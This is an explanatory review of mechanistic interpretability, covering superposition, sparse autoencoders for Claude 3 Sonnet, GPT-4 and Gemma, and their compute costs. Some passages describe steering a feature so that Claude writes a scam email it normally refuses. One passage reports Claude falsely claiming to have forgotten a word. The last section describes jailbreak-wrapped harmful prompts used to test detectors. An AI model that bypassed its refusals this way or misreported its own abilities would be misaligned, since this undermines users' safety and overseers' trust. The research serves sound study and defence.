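# Recent breakthroughs in mechanistic interpretability and the compute that further progress needs

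## What it means to reverse-engineer a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms a person can follow. The field exists because developers don't write the rules a language model uses to answer a question. They design a training process that automatically sets billions of numbers inside the network, and in almost all cases they don't understand the resulting mechanisms, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers. Much of the earlier interpretability research was meant to explain single decisions, such as which parts of a photograph led a classifier to label it a dog, whereas mechanistic researchers try to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems. The review sets a practical test for success, which is that knowledge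 of the mechanism should let a person predict the network's behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or do something else useful, such as control the network more precisely.

Researchers can now read parts of models that nobody could read three years ago. As of late 2023, the leading methods had worked only on fairly small language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied one of these methods to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They wrote that extracting every readable unit from every layer would probably take much more computation than training the model had. They considered this untenable and said the field had to find much more efficient algorithms.

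That judgment was about the methods of 2024 and may no longer hold. Compute may also not be what the field most lacks, since a researcher with unlimited chips would still have to tell a right explanation from a wrong one. Either way, much remains unexplained. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026).

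People speak of breakthroughs in mechanistic interpretability partly because MIT Technology Review (2026) put the field on its January list of ten breakthrough technologies, citing work from 2024 and 2025 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Will Douglas Heaven, who wrote the entry, added that researchers disagree about how far the techniques can go.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Given the prompt "The Danube flows into the Black", a competent model will continue with "Sea". A small program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose each of the six words is one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token. A vector is a list of numbers, and in a large model it contains thousands of them.

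That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Anthropic researchers introduced this way of looking at transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). For the token at position $t$ and layer $\ell$, in the notation of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), the update is

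$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

Because layers only ever add, a later layer can pick up something that a much earlier one wrote.

The attention term moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how each head weights the residual streams of the current and earlier tokens, gathers information from them and writes it into the current stream. At the start, the vector for "Black" contains nothing about rivers, so "Friday" or "market" would be as good a continuation as "Sea". Attention heads can then add information about "Danube" and "flows into" to that vector.

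The MLP term (for multilayer perceptron) works on one token position at a time, and its parts are the neurons. In the simplest design,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(r) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot r + b_i)$$

The activation $a_i$ of neuron $i$ is higher the better the residual stream $r$ matches the neuron's reading vector $w_i$. The function $\sigma$ is often a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so a poor match gives an activation of zero. The neuron then multiplies its fixed writing vector $v_i$ by $a_i$ and adds the result to the stream. Many recent models use two reading vectors for each neuron, but the writing step is the same. For example, a neuron might respond to a river that flows somewhere and write a vector that favors "Sea". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at "Black" into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

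The entries of $w_i$, $v_i$ and $b_i$, and the similar numbers inside the attention heads, are the model's parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterward, while the model computes new activations for every prompt. Heaven, in the same issue of MIT Technology Review, estimated that the parameters of a 200-billion-parameter model, printed in 14-point type, would cover San Francisco. Anyone who has a copy of the model can print every parameter and activation, but the numbers don't come with labels saying what they mean.

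### Units and circuits

Reverse engineering a network involves finding the units it computes with, usually called features, and working out how they combine into circuits. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for something a person can name, such as "this text is about a river". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines a circuit as the path through a model's components that computes some behavior. The program goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on image classifiers by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. It proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits turn up in different models. If the last claim is true, some of what researchers learn about one model will apply to others.

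The Danube prompt shows why a list of features is not enough. In one circuit that would produce "Sea", early layers write a river feature at "Danube", an attention head copies it to "Black", and neurons that respond to "Black" together with a river's destination raise the score of "Sea". Another model could produce the same output because it had memorized that "Danube" and "Black" go with "Sea", without representing rivers. The two models would give different answers for a river that neither had seen in training, and a researcher can tell them apart before testing them on such a river only by knowing the circuit. Anthropic made the same point when it announced the Claude 3 Sonnet work, saying that knowing which representations a model has is not enough to know how the model uses them.

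The best-known example of a finished explanation comes from a tiny model. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, rather than adding and then subtracting 12 as a person would. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, combines the two angles using the trigonometric rules for adding them, and picks the answer that best fits the combined angle. Because angles repeat after a full turn, the method needs no separate step for wrapping around. Sharkey and colleagues cite it as a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect, and as a reason not to assume that models solve problems the way people do.

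Researchers reverse-engineer a neural network in three steps. They break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test those hypotheses. When a test fails, either the hypothesis was wrong or the researchers broke the network into the wrong parts. Most of the field's difficulties so far have come from choosing the parts.

### Why researchers stopped reading neurons directly

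The neuron is the obvious unit to divide a network into. Since $\sigma$ acts on each neuron's number separately, training somewhat favors lining features up with neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate all its vectors and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads them without changing what the model computes. There is therefore no reason to expect its 500th coordinate, for example, to mean anything.

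Early studies of image classifiers found some neurons that a person could name, such as curve detectors, and many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor*, Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that this neuron detects a V shape common to both. Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons matching one clean feature seemed to be rare in large language models. This is a serious obstacle to finding circuits. If a neuron fires on both cats and cars, researchers cannot tell which one the model has found from the neuron's activation alone, or from its connection to the next neuron.

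The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can happen in a small network with five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in. They varied how often each feature was present. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

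The pentagon's geometry shows why rarity matters. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, reading along either neighboring direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, and reading along either of the two farther directions gives about −0.81. A ReLU sets the false negative readings to zero, and a small negative bias removes the false 0.31 readings, so the network recovers the one active feature. But if two features that are not neighbors are active together, their vectors add up to one that points along the direction between them. The absent feature in that direction then gets a reading of 0.62, while the two active features get only 0.19 each. The scheme therefore works only if features seldom coincide. Many real concepts meet that condition, since most text has nothing to do with the Danube. Large networks also have room for far more features because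 they have many more than two dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, most features cannot have a neuron to themselves. Each one spreads over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several features. We would therefore expect to see polysemantic neurons, but that doesn't prove that superposition is why they occur in large models. Elhage and colleagues worked with small networks and synthetic data, and wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Two years later, Templeton and colleagues still called the theory useful but not well tested.

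If this hypothesis is right, an activation vector $x$ is approximately a sum $\sum_i f_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are feature directions and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Researchers can observe only $x$. They don't know the directions, the strengths or even the number of features, and infinitely many combinations of these could produce the same vector. There are far fewer possibilities when millions of vectors must each be a sum of only a few directions from one shared list. Mathematicians call the problem of finding that list dictionary learning. To solve it, researchers train a second network, most often a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the subject model.

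Looking at a neuron takes no more compute than running the model, but a dictionary needs its own training run, and a longer list of features needs a bigger run. If single neurons turned out to be readable after all, much of this compute would be unnecessary.

### Correlation and cause

Suppose a researcher finds a direction that is active at "Black" in the Danube prompt and in hundreds of other passages about rivers that reach the sea. This correlational evidence shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one labelled property, gives the same kind of evidence. It may succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property.

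Researchers get causal evidence by changing the unit and watching the output. They can set the direction's activation to zero and see whether the probability of "Sea" falls. They can also steer the model by adding the direction while it processes "The big discounts start on Black" and see whether "Sea" gains on "Friday". A third technique, patching, copies activations from one run into another. Researchers run both prompts, take the vector at "Black" in some middle layer of the discount run, and paste it into the Danube run at the same layer. If the model now answers "Friday", that vector carried the information that decided the answer. Pasting in one component's output at a time narrows the search to particular heads and neurons.

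Templeton and colleagues trust a feature's label only if the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and changing the feature changes behavior as the label predicts. Interventions can still mislead. Steering often pushes an activation far above any value it reaches in normal use, so the effect on the output doesn't establish what the feature ordinarily does. Removing a unit may also have no visible effect even if the network normally uses it, because another part of the network can supply the same information.

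### How researchers count compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (Writers also use FLOPS for operations per second, which is a speed.) Running a finished model is called inference. To process one token, a standard transformer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so inference takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training takes about three times as many, because after each forward pass it must also work backward through the network to calculate how to adjust every parameter. The usual rule of thumb is therefore 6 FLOP per parameter per token of training text.

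Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens thus takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The same job can be measured in chip-hours, the number of chips of a given type multiplied by the hours they run. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center processor, has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations per second in the number format typical of training, and real jobs might reach 40% of that. At that rate, the training run takes a little over 80 H100-hours, or about three and a half days on one chip. Chip-hours are closer to what a laboratory pays for, but they depend on the chip and on how well the software uses it, so FLOP counts allow fairer comparisons between projects.

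Interpretability work uses compute for both inference and training. To build a dictionary for that small model, a researcher first runs the model over a large body of text and records its activations. For a billion tokens, this inference takes $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, or less than an hour and a half on one H100. The researcher then trains the second network, which takes an amount of compute that depends on the network's size and the number of activations it is trained on. Templeton and colleagues warned that finding a complete set of features, which would require dictionaries for every layer, would take more compute than training the model itself.

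## Sparse dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In the first half of 2024, two teams extended sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from small transformers to commercial models. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 and posted the work to arXiv in May 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described a dictionary for GPT-4 in June 2024. Both companies have since replaced these models several times, but the two projects produced the first estimates of the compute needed for a full dictionary of a large model.

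### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ from the subject model and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary. The second, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$. Researchers often call the entries latents, since not every entry turns out to be a feature. In Anthropic's design, the strength of latent $i$ and the rebuilt vector are

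$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the latent's reading vector, $d_i$ is its direction, and $b_i$ and $b$ are learned offsets. The formula is nearly the same as for an MLP layer, but an SAE has far more hidden units than $x$ has numbers, and it is trained to reproduce its input.

With millions of latents available, an SAE could easily rebuild $x$ by activating thousands of them slightly, and nobody could read the result. The training therefore needs a rule that keeps most strengths at zero. Anthropic used an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the strengths to the loss. If every direction has length 1, the loss for one activation vector is

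$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of strength. Training adjusts the reading vectors, directions and offsets to minimize the average loss. Researchers supply no labels and interpret each latent only after training.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0) for "river", (0.6, 0.8) for "lake" and (0, −1) for "discount". At "Black" in the Danube prompt, the activation is $x = (3, 0.2)$. Let the reading vectors equal the directions, and let the offsets $b_i$ be −0.5, −2 and −0.5. The dot products with $x$ are 3, 1.96 and −0.2. Adding the offsets gives 2.5, −0.04 and −0.7, and the ReLU turns these into 2.5, 0 and 0. With $b$ at zero, the decoder rebuilds the vector as (2.5, 0). The squared error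 is $0.5^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.29$, and with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is 2.5, so the loss is 2.79.

The same dictionary could rebuild $x$ perfectly, with "river" at 2.85 and "lake" at 0.25, but the penalty would then be 3.10, so the loss would be higher. This is how the penalty produces sparse answers, but it also makes training push strengths below the values that fit best. Setting "river" to 3 would fit $x$ better than 2.5 does, but it would raise the loss to 3.04. Templeton and colleagues believed that this shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs, and that more compute wouldn't fix it.

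OpenAI's team dropped the penalty, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. Their TopK encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. In the example, with $k = 1$ and no offsets, the encoder keeps "river" at 3 and the decoder rebuilds (3, 0), for a loss of 0.04. This method avoids shrinkage and lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. But every token gets exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated its content, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal.

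### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream at a single layer halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

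The team found features for famous people, countries, neighborhoods, types in code and positions in a list. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on text about the bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. Another feature responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Because it also responded to division by zero and other faults, the team concluded that it represented errors in code.

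To check such labels, the team had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features. Text that strongly activated a feature nearly always matched its label, but the match was worse for text that only weakly activated it. The team had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present.

They then tested whether the features affected the output by fixing a feature's strength while Claude was running. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. With the code-error feature turned up, Claude produced an error message for a correct program. With it turned far down, Claude responded to a faulty program with the output the program would have had without the fault. Claude normally refused to write scam emails, but it wrote one when they turned up a feature for such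 emails. They also asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer can't do, and Claude claimed that it had. After they turned up a feature for inner conflict, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it.

Most of these tests set features to strengths far outside their normal range. The team got evidence closer to ordinary use by switching off active features one at a time. On the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", they measured how much more likely Claude was to answer "Sacramento" than "Albany". The five features with the largest effect represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These look like the intermediate steps of the inference. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt, so a researcher who looked only at the most active features would have missed it. The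 team called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the same method found only features of the input or the output.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. Many latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million latents live. The team also could not find features for some of Claude's knowledge. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

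### Why a complete dictionary could cost more than the model

The team checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods lacked their own features. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training text. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

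Templeton and colleagues state that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training the model. They give no figure, but their paper contains the steps of an argument for the claim. The compute for training an SAE is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of training data. If a concept has to appear some fixed number of times in the data for an SAE to learn it, then rarer concepts need proportionally more data. Both factors then grow with the number of features sought, so compute grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion is an 83-fold increase, which would take about 7,000 times as much compute. One would then have to repeat this for every layer.

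The size of such a dictionary makes the claim plausible. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so this estimate uses a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and 8,192 numbers in its residual stream. Each latent needs a reading vector and a direction, both 8,192 numbers long. A dictionary of a billion latents for one layer would therefore have about 16 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the whole model.

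The weakest step in this estimate is its assumption about training data. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE on GPT-4 grew only as about the 0.65th power of the number of latents. If that trend continued, the 83-fold larger dictionary would need about 1,500 times as much compute, rather than 7,000. They added that the trend can't continue forever, because each latent would eventually get almost no training signal. It is also unclear what a complete dictionary would be. Templeton's team had no estimate of the number of features and weren't sure that "all the features" was the right way to think about it. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other features. For instance, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

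The statement was therefore an informed guess about one method. The team suggested reducing the compute that method needs by splitting the dictionary into parts, so that only some run on each token, or by learning rare features from less data.

### OpenAI's scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, on activations for 40 billion tokens from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. To reduce the number of dead latents, they started each latent's reading vector in the same direction as its writing vector and added a second loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Only 7% of the latents were dead, compared with as many as 90% in tests without these measures. Even at OpenAI, the team lacked the compute to train this SAE until its error stopped falling.

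They also measured how the error falls as compute rises. The conference version of the paper, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), gives the fitted curve:

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

$L$ is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. $C$ is the FLOP used to train the SAE as a fraction of the FLOP used to pretrain GPT-4. As $C$ increases 10,000-fold across the chart, from around a billionth to around a hundred-thousandth, the curve falls from about 0.41 to 0.24.

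Only the second term shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies it by $10^{-0.084}$, or about 0.82, an 18% reduction. Halving it takes $2^{1/0.084}$, or about 3,800, times the compute. Starting from $C = 10^{-5}$, that would be nearly 4% of GPT-4's pretraining compute for a single layer, and the total error would still be 0.16. If the curve held that far, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining would have an error of about 0.15. This last figure illustrates how flat the curve is, but it isn't a forecast, because it extrapolates 100,000-fold beyond the chart.

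The constant implies that no amount of compute would bring the error of this kind of SAE below 9% of the variance. The team had not expected such a floor, but including one made the curve fit much better. They suggested that activations may contain structure other than sparse sums of directions, or unstructured noise. A second formula, fitted to the number of latents and $k$, has a floor that falls from about 0.20 at $k = 32$ to 0.18 at $k = 128$, so the 0.09 isn't a fixed property of GPT-4. The team also found that larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error.

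To test whether the SAE's reconstruction error mattered, Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real residual stream. Its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This figure is more informative than a more common measure, on which the same SAE scores 98.2%. That measure compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole residual stream to zero, which is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. A person who understood all 16 million latents would therefore understand a much weaker model than GPT-4. The team also wrote that a large fraction of the latent activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

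### Whether larger dictionaries recover more true features

A dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error without containing more of the model's own features. Gao and colleagues gave the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

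Real dictionaries gain some new features as they grow. Anthropic's two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the same region of the smallest one. OpenAI's larger SAEs generally did better on the team's other tests, such as whether a single latent could pick out a known property like the sentiment of a text.

But some of the added latents divide up features that a smaller dictionary already had, which researchers call feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a punctuation feature that might split into features for question marks, periods and commas. Each of these is interpretable, but the dictionary would then lack the general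 concept of punctuation, which the model may use. They also cite a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. In a dictionary that grew from 1 million latents to 2 million, about 670,000 would thus represent new concepts, and the other 1.33 million would cover roughly what the original million did.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an example from *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a latent for words starting with S does not activate on the word "short". The training loss favors this outcome. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular unit vectors and adds both when it reads "short". An accurate dictionary would activate two latents with strength 1 each, for an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. But the SAE can instead learn a single latent for "short" that points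 along the sum of the two vectors. This latent reconstructs the same sum with strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$. With TopK, the merged latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. In both cases, a researcher who relied on the S latent to find words starting with S would miss "short".

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Using more compute for a larger dictionary therefore makes absorption worse. The review adds that a dictionary with absorption can still describe the model correctly, just in different units. However, an inactive latent does not prove that its concept is absent.

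Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to say how many of them a dictionary has found. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues treat this as a separate question from whether latents are readable or useful. They point out that more than one dictionary may fit the data even when reconstruction error is low. They also list reasons why a search for a feature might fail, including too little relevant training data and an encoder that computes feature strengths badly. Some of the London boroughs missing from Claude's dictionary might therefore have turned up in one of the same size trained on more text about London. The survey cites work in which specialized sampling of the training data improved access to rare concepts.

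Researchers can count how many true features an SAE recovers if they generate the data themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones, which matches Anthropic's results for elements and cities. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the other types recovered 3 of the 3,200.

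TopK's advantage depends on choosing the right $k$. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another synthetic experiment in which it recovered 98.4% of 128 features at $k = 20$ but only 23.4% at $k = 50$. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 training runs on data with nested features, such as "short" within "starts with S". None recovered the full dictionary, although reconstruction was almost perfect. Synthetic data may be harder or easier than real activations, so these percentages don't carry over to GPT-4. The experiments do show that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well even when most of its features are wrong.

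Some features may also span more than one direction. For example, a network can represent a number as an angle on a circle. An SAE can cover that circle with more and more latents, each for a small arc, and every new latent lowers the error a little without revealing a new concept. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) showed mathematically in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that, under some conditions, such shapes make an SAE learn far fewer features than it has latents. They could not settle whether real SAEs meet those conditions. If they do, part of the improvement along OpenAI's curve comes from covering the same shapes more finely.

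Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on two real language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, while holding parts of each SAE at or near random values. On the usual quality scores, these restricted SAEs came close to normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for readability and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. One of the restrictions was mild, since it let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves a good deal of room for learning. Even so, scores this close don't establish that a dictionary has found the right directions.

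Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead randomized the subject model, training SAEs on versions of the Pythia language models that had random parameters and so no learned computation to find. In many cases the latents got readability scores similar to those from the trained models, particularly in the larger models. But at every depth of the random models, most latents were active on only one or a few specific tokens, whereas latents in later layers of the trained models were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. The SAEs had therefore captured something the models learned in training that the readability score did not measure.

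## Dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma models

Anthropic and OpenAI each trained their largest dictionaries on a single layer of a model whose size they kept secret. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries for every layer of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B (the names give the approximate number of parameters in billions). Anyone can download these models, and the company published much of the data on how much compute the dictionaries took. For Claude and GPT-4, the compute needed to cover every layer has to be extrapolated.

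### What it took to cover two small models

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at three places in each layer: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the layer has added both. The 2B model has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42, which makes 204 places. They trained two sizes of dictionary at each place, the smaller with about 16,000 latents and the larger with 65,000 or 131,000. They repeated most of this training at several levels of sparsity, so the full release contains over 2,000 SAEs. It also includes dictionaries for three layers of the larger Gemma 2 27B, and dictionaries with a million latents for three layers of each of the two smaller models.

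These SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. A latent's strength is set to zero if it is below the threshold and left unchanged if it is above. In the earlier river example, a threshold of 0.5 would leave "river" at 3, whereas the ReLU with its offset cut it to 2.5. The training penalty depends only on how many latents are active, so it avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary.

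Gemma Scope used about 15% as much compute as the training of Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024). That comparison leaves out the compute used to run the larger model from which Gemma 2 9B partly learned. Lieberum and colleagues put the project's compute at over 20% of what was used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so Gemma Scope took at least $6 \times 10^{22}$. That is roughly 43,000 hours, or five years, on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed.

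The team also had to store about 20 pebibytes (about 23 million gigabytes) of activations. A token of text takes only a few bytes, but its residual-stream vector in the 9B model contains 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, or about 14 kilobytes. Most of the SAEs trained on 4 or 8 billion tokens, and storing 8 billion of these vectors takes about 100 tebibytes for a single place in one layer. Covering every place in the 2B and 9B models took about 17 pebibytes. Longer training runs, the 27B model and some spare tokens account for the rest.

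Lieberum and colleagues stored Gemma's activations on disk rather than running the model again whenever they needed them, because they wanted to train many SAEs on the same activations. They calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than regenerating it once. SAEs are so shallow that they process activations very quickly, and a single one for the 9B model needed more than a gibibyte per second to avoid waiting for the disk. The team therefore built servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training runs.

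### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025 Google DeepMind extended coverage to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. The project used about 110 petabytes of storage and trained over 1 trillion parameters, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs at the same three places in every layer, with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. The team also added transcoders for every layer. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input using a few active latents, so researchers can use it to study what the layer computes as well as what it contains. For four layers of each model, the team trained a wider range of sizes, up to a million latents for the residual stream. They also used Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of a dictionary reconstruct the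 activations on its own. This encourages the SAE to keep general features when it adds specific ones, which reduces absorption.

The residual stream of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers per token, so a dictionary with 262,000 latents has about 2.8 billion parameters. One such dictionary for each of the model's 62 layers comes to about 175 billion parameters, more than six times as many as the model itself. Dictionaries for other places in the model and other levels of sparsity help bring the total to a trillion.

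Storage grew about fivefold for similar reasons. The five Gemma 3 models produce about 646,000 residual-stream numbers per token across all layers, compared with 210,000 for the two Gemma 2 models that the first release covered fully. That alone would triple the storage if the team kept a similar number of tokens. The team also had to store the inputs of every MLP for the transcoders and activations from conversations for the chat dictionaries.

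Dictionaries that span several layers need even more computing resources. The team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. A cross-layer transcoder's latents can write to the layer they read from and to every later one. The parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, because each pair of layers needs its own set of writing vectors. A model with 26 layers has 351 such pairs, counting each layer paired with itself, and one with 62 layers has 1,953. McDougall and colleagues kept computation roughly proportional to the number of layers by skipping inactive latents, but they still had to split the parameters across many chips.

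The dictionaries cover every layer but may not capture every feature. Most layers got at most 262,000 latents, while Anthropic's largest dictionary for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million. If the rule that Templeton's team found for Claude also holds for Gemma, a dictionary with 262,000 latents will probably lack a separate latent for any concept that appears less than about once in 262,000 tokens. Using the dictionaries also takes compute. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests the 16,000-latent transcoders for tracing circuits, because wider ones can need a very large amount of compute on the bigger models.

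### Simple probes did better at detecting harmful intent

The team had already stopped prioritizing basic SAE research by the time it released Gemma Scope 2, mainly because of a test that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025. They tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful user requests to a chat model, a task they chose because people outside interpretability care about it.

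The training set had 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. A second set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from training, so a detector that had learned only the quirks of the first set would do badly on it.

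The simple method was a linear probe with one weight for each of the 3,584 numbers in the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version. Smith and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

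The SAE probes could use only a few latents. They could not fit the training data with one latent, but with around 20 they fit it and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind. They still did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. The team had expected that limiting a probe to a few readable concepts would make it ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so generalize better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

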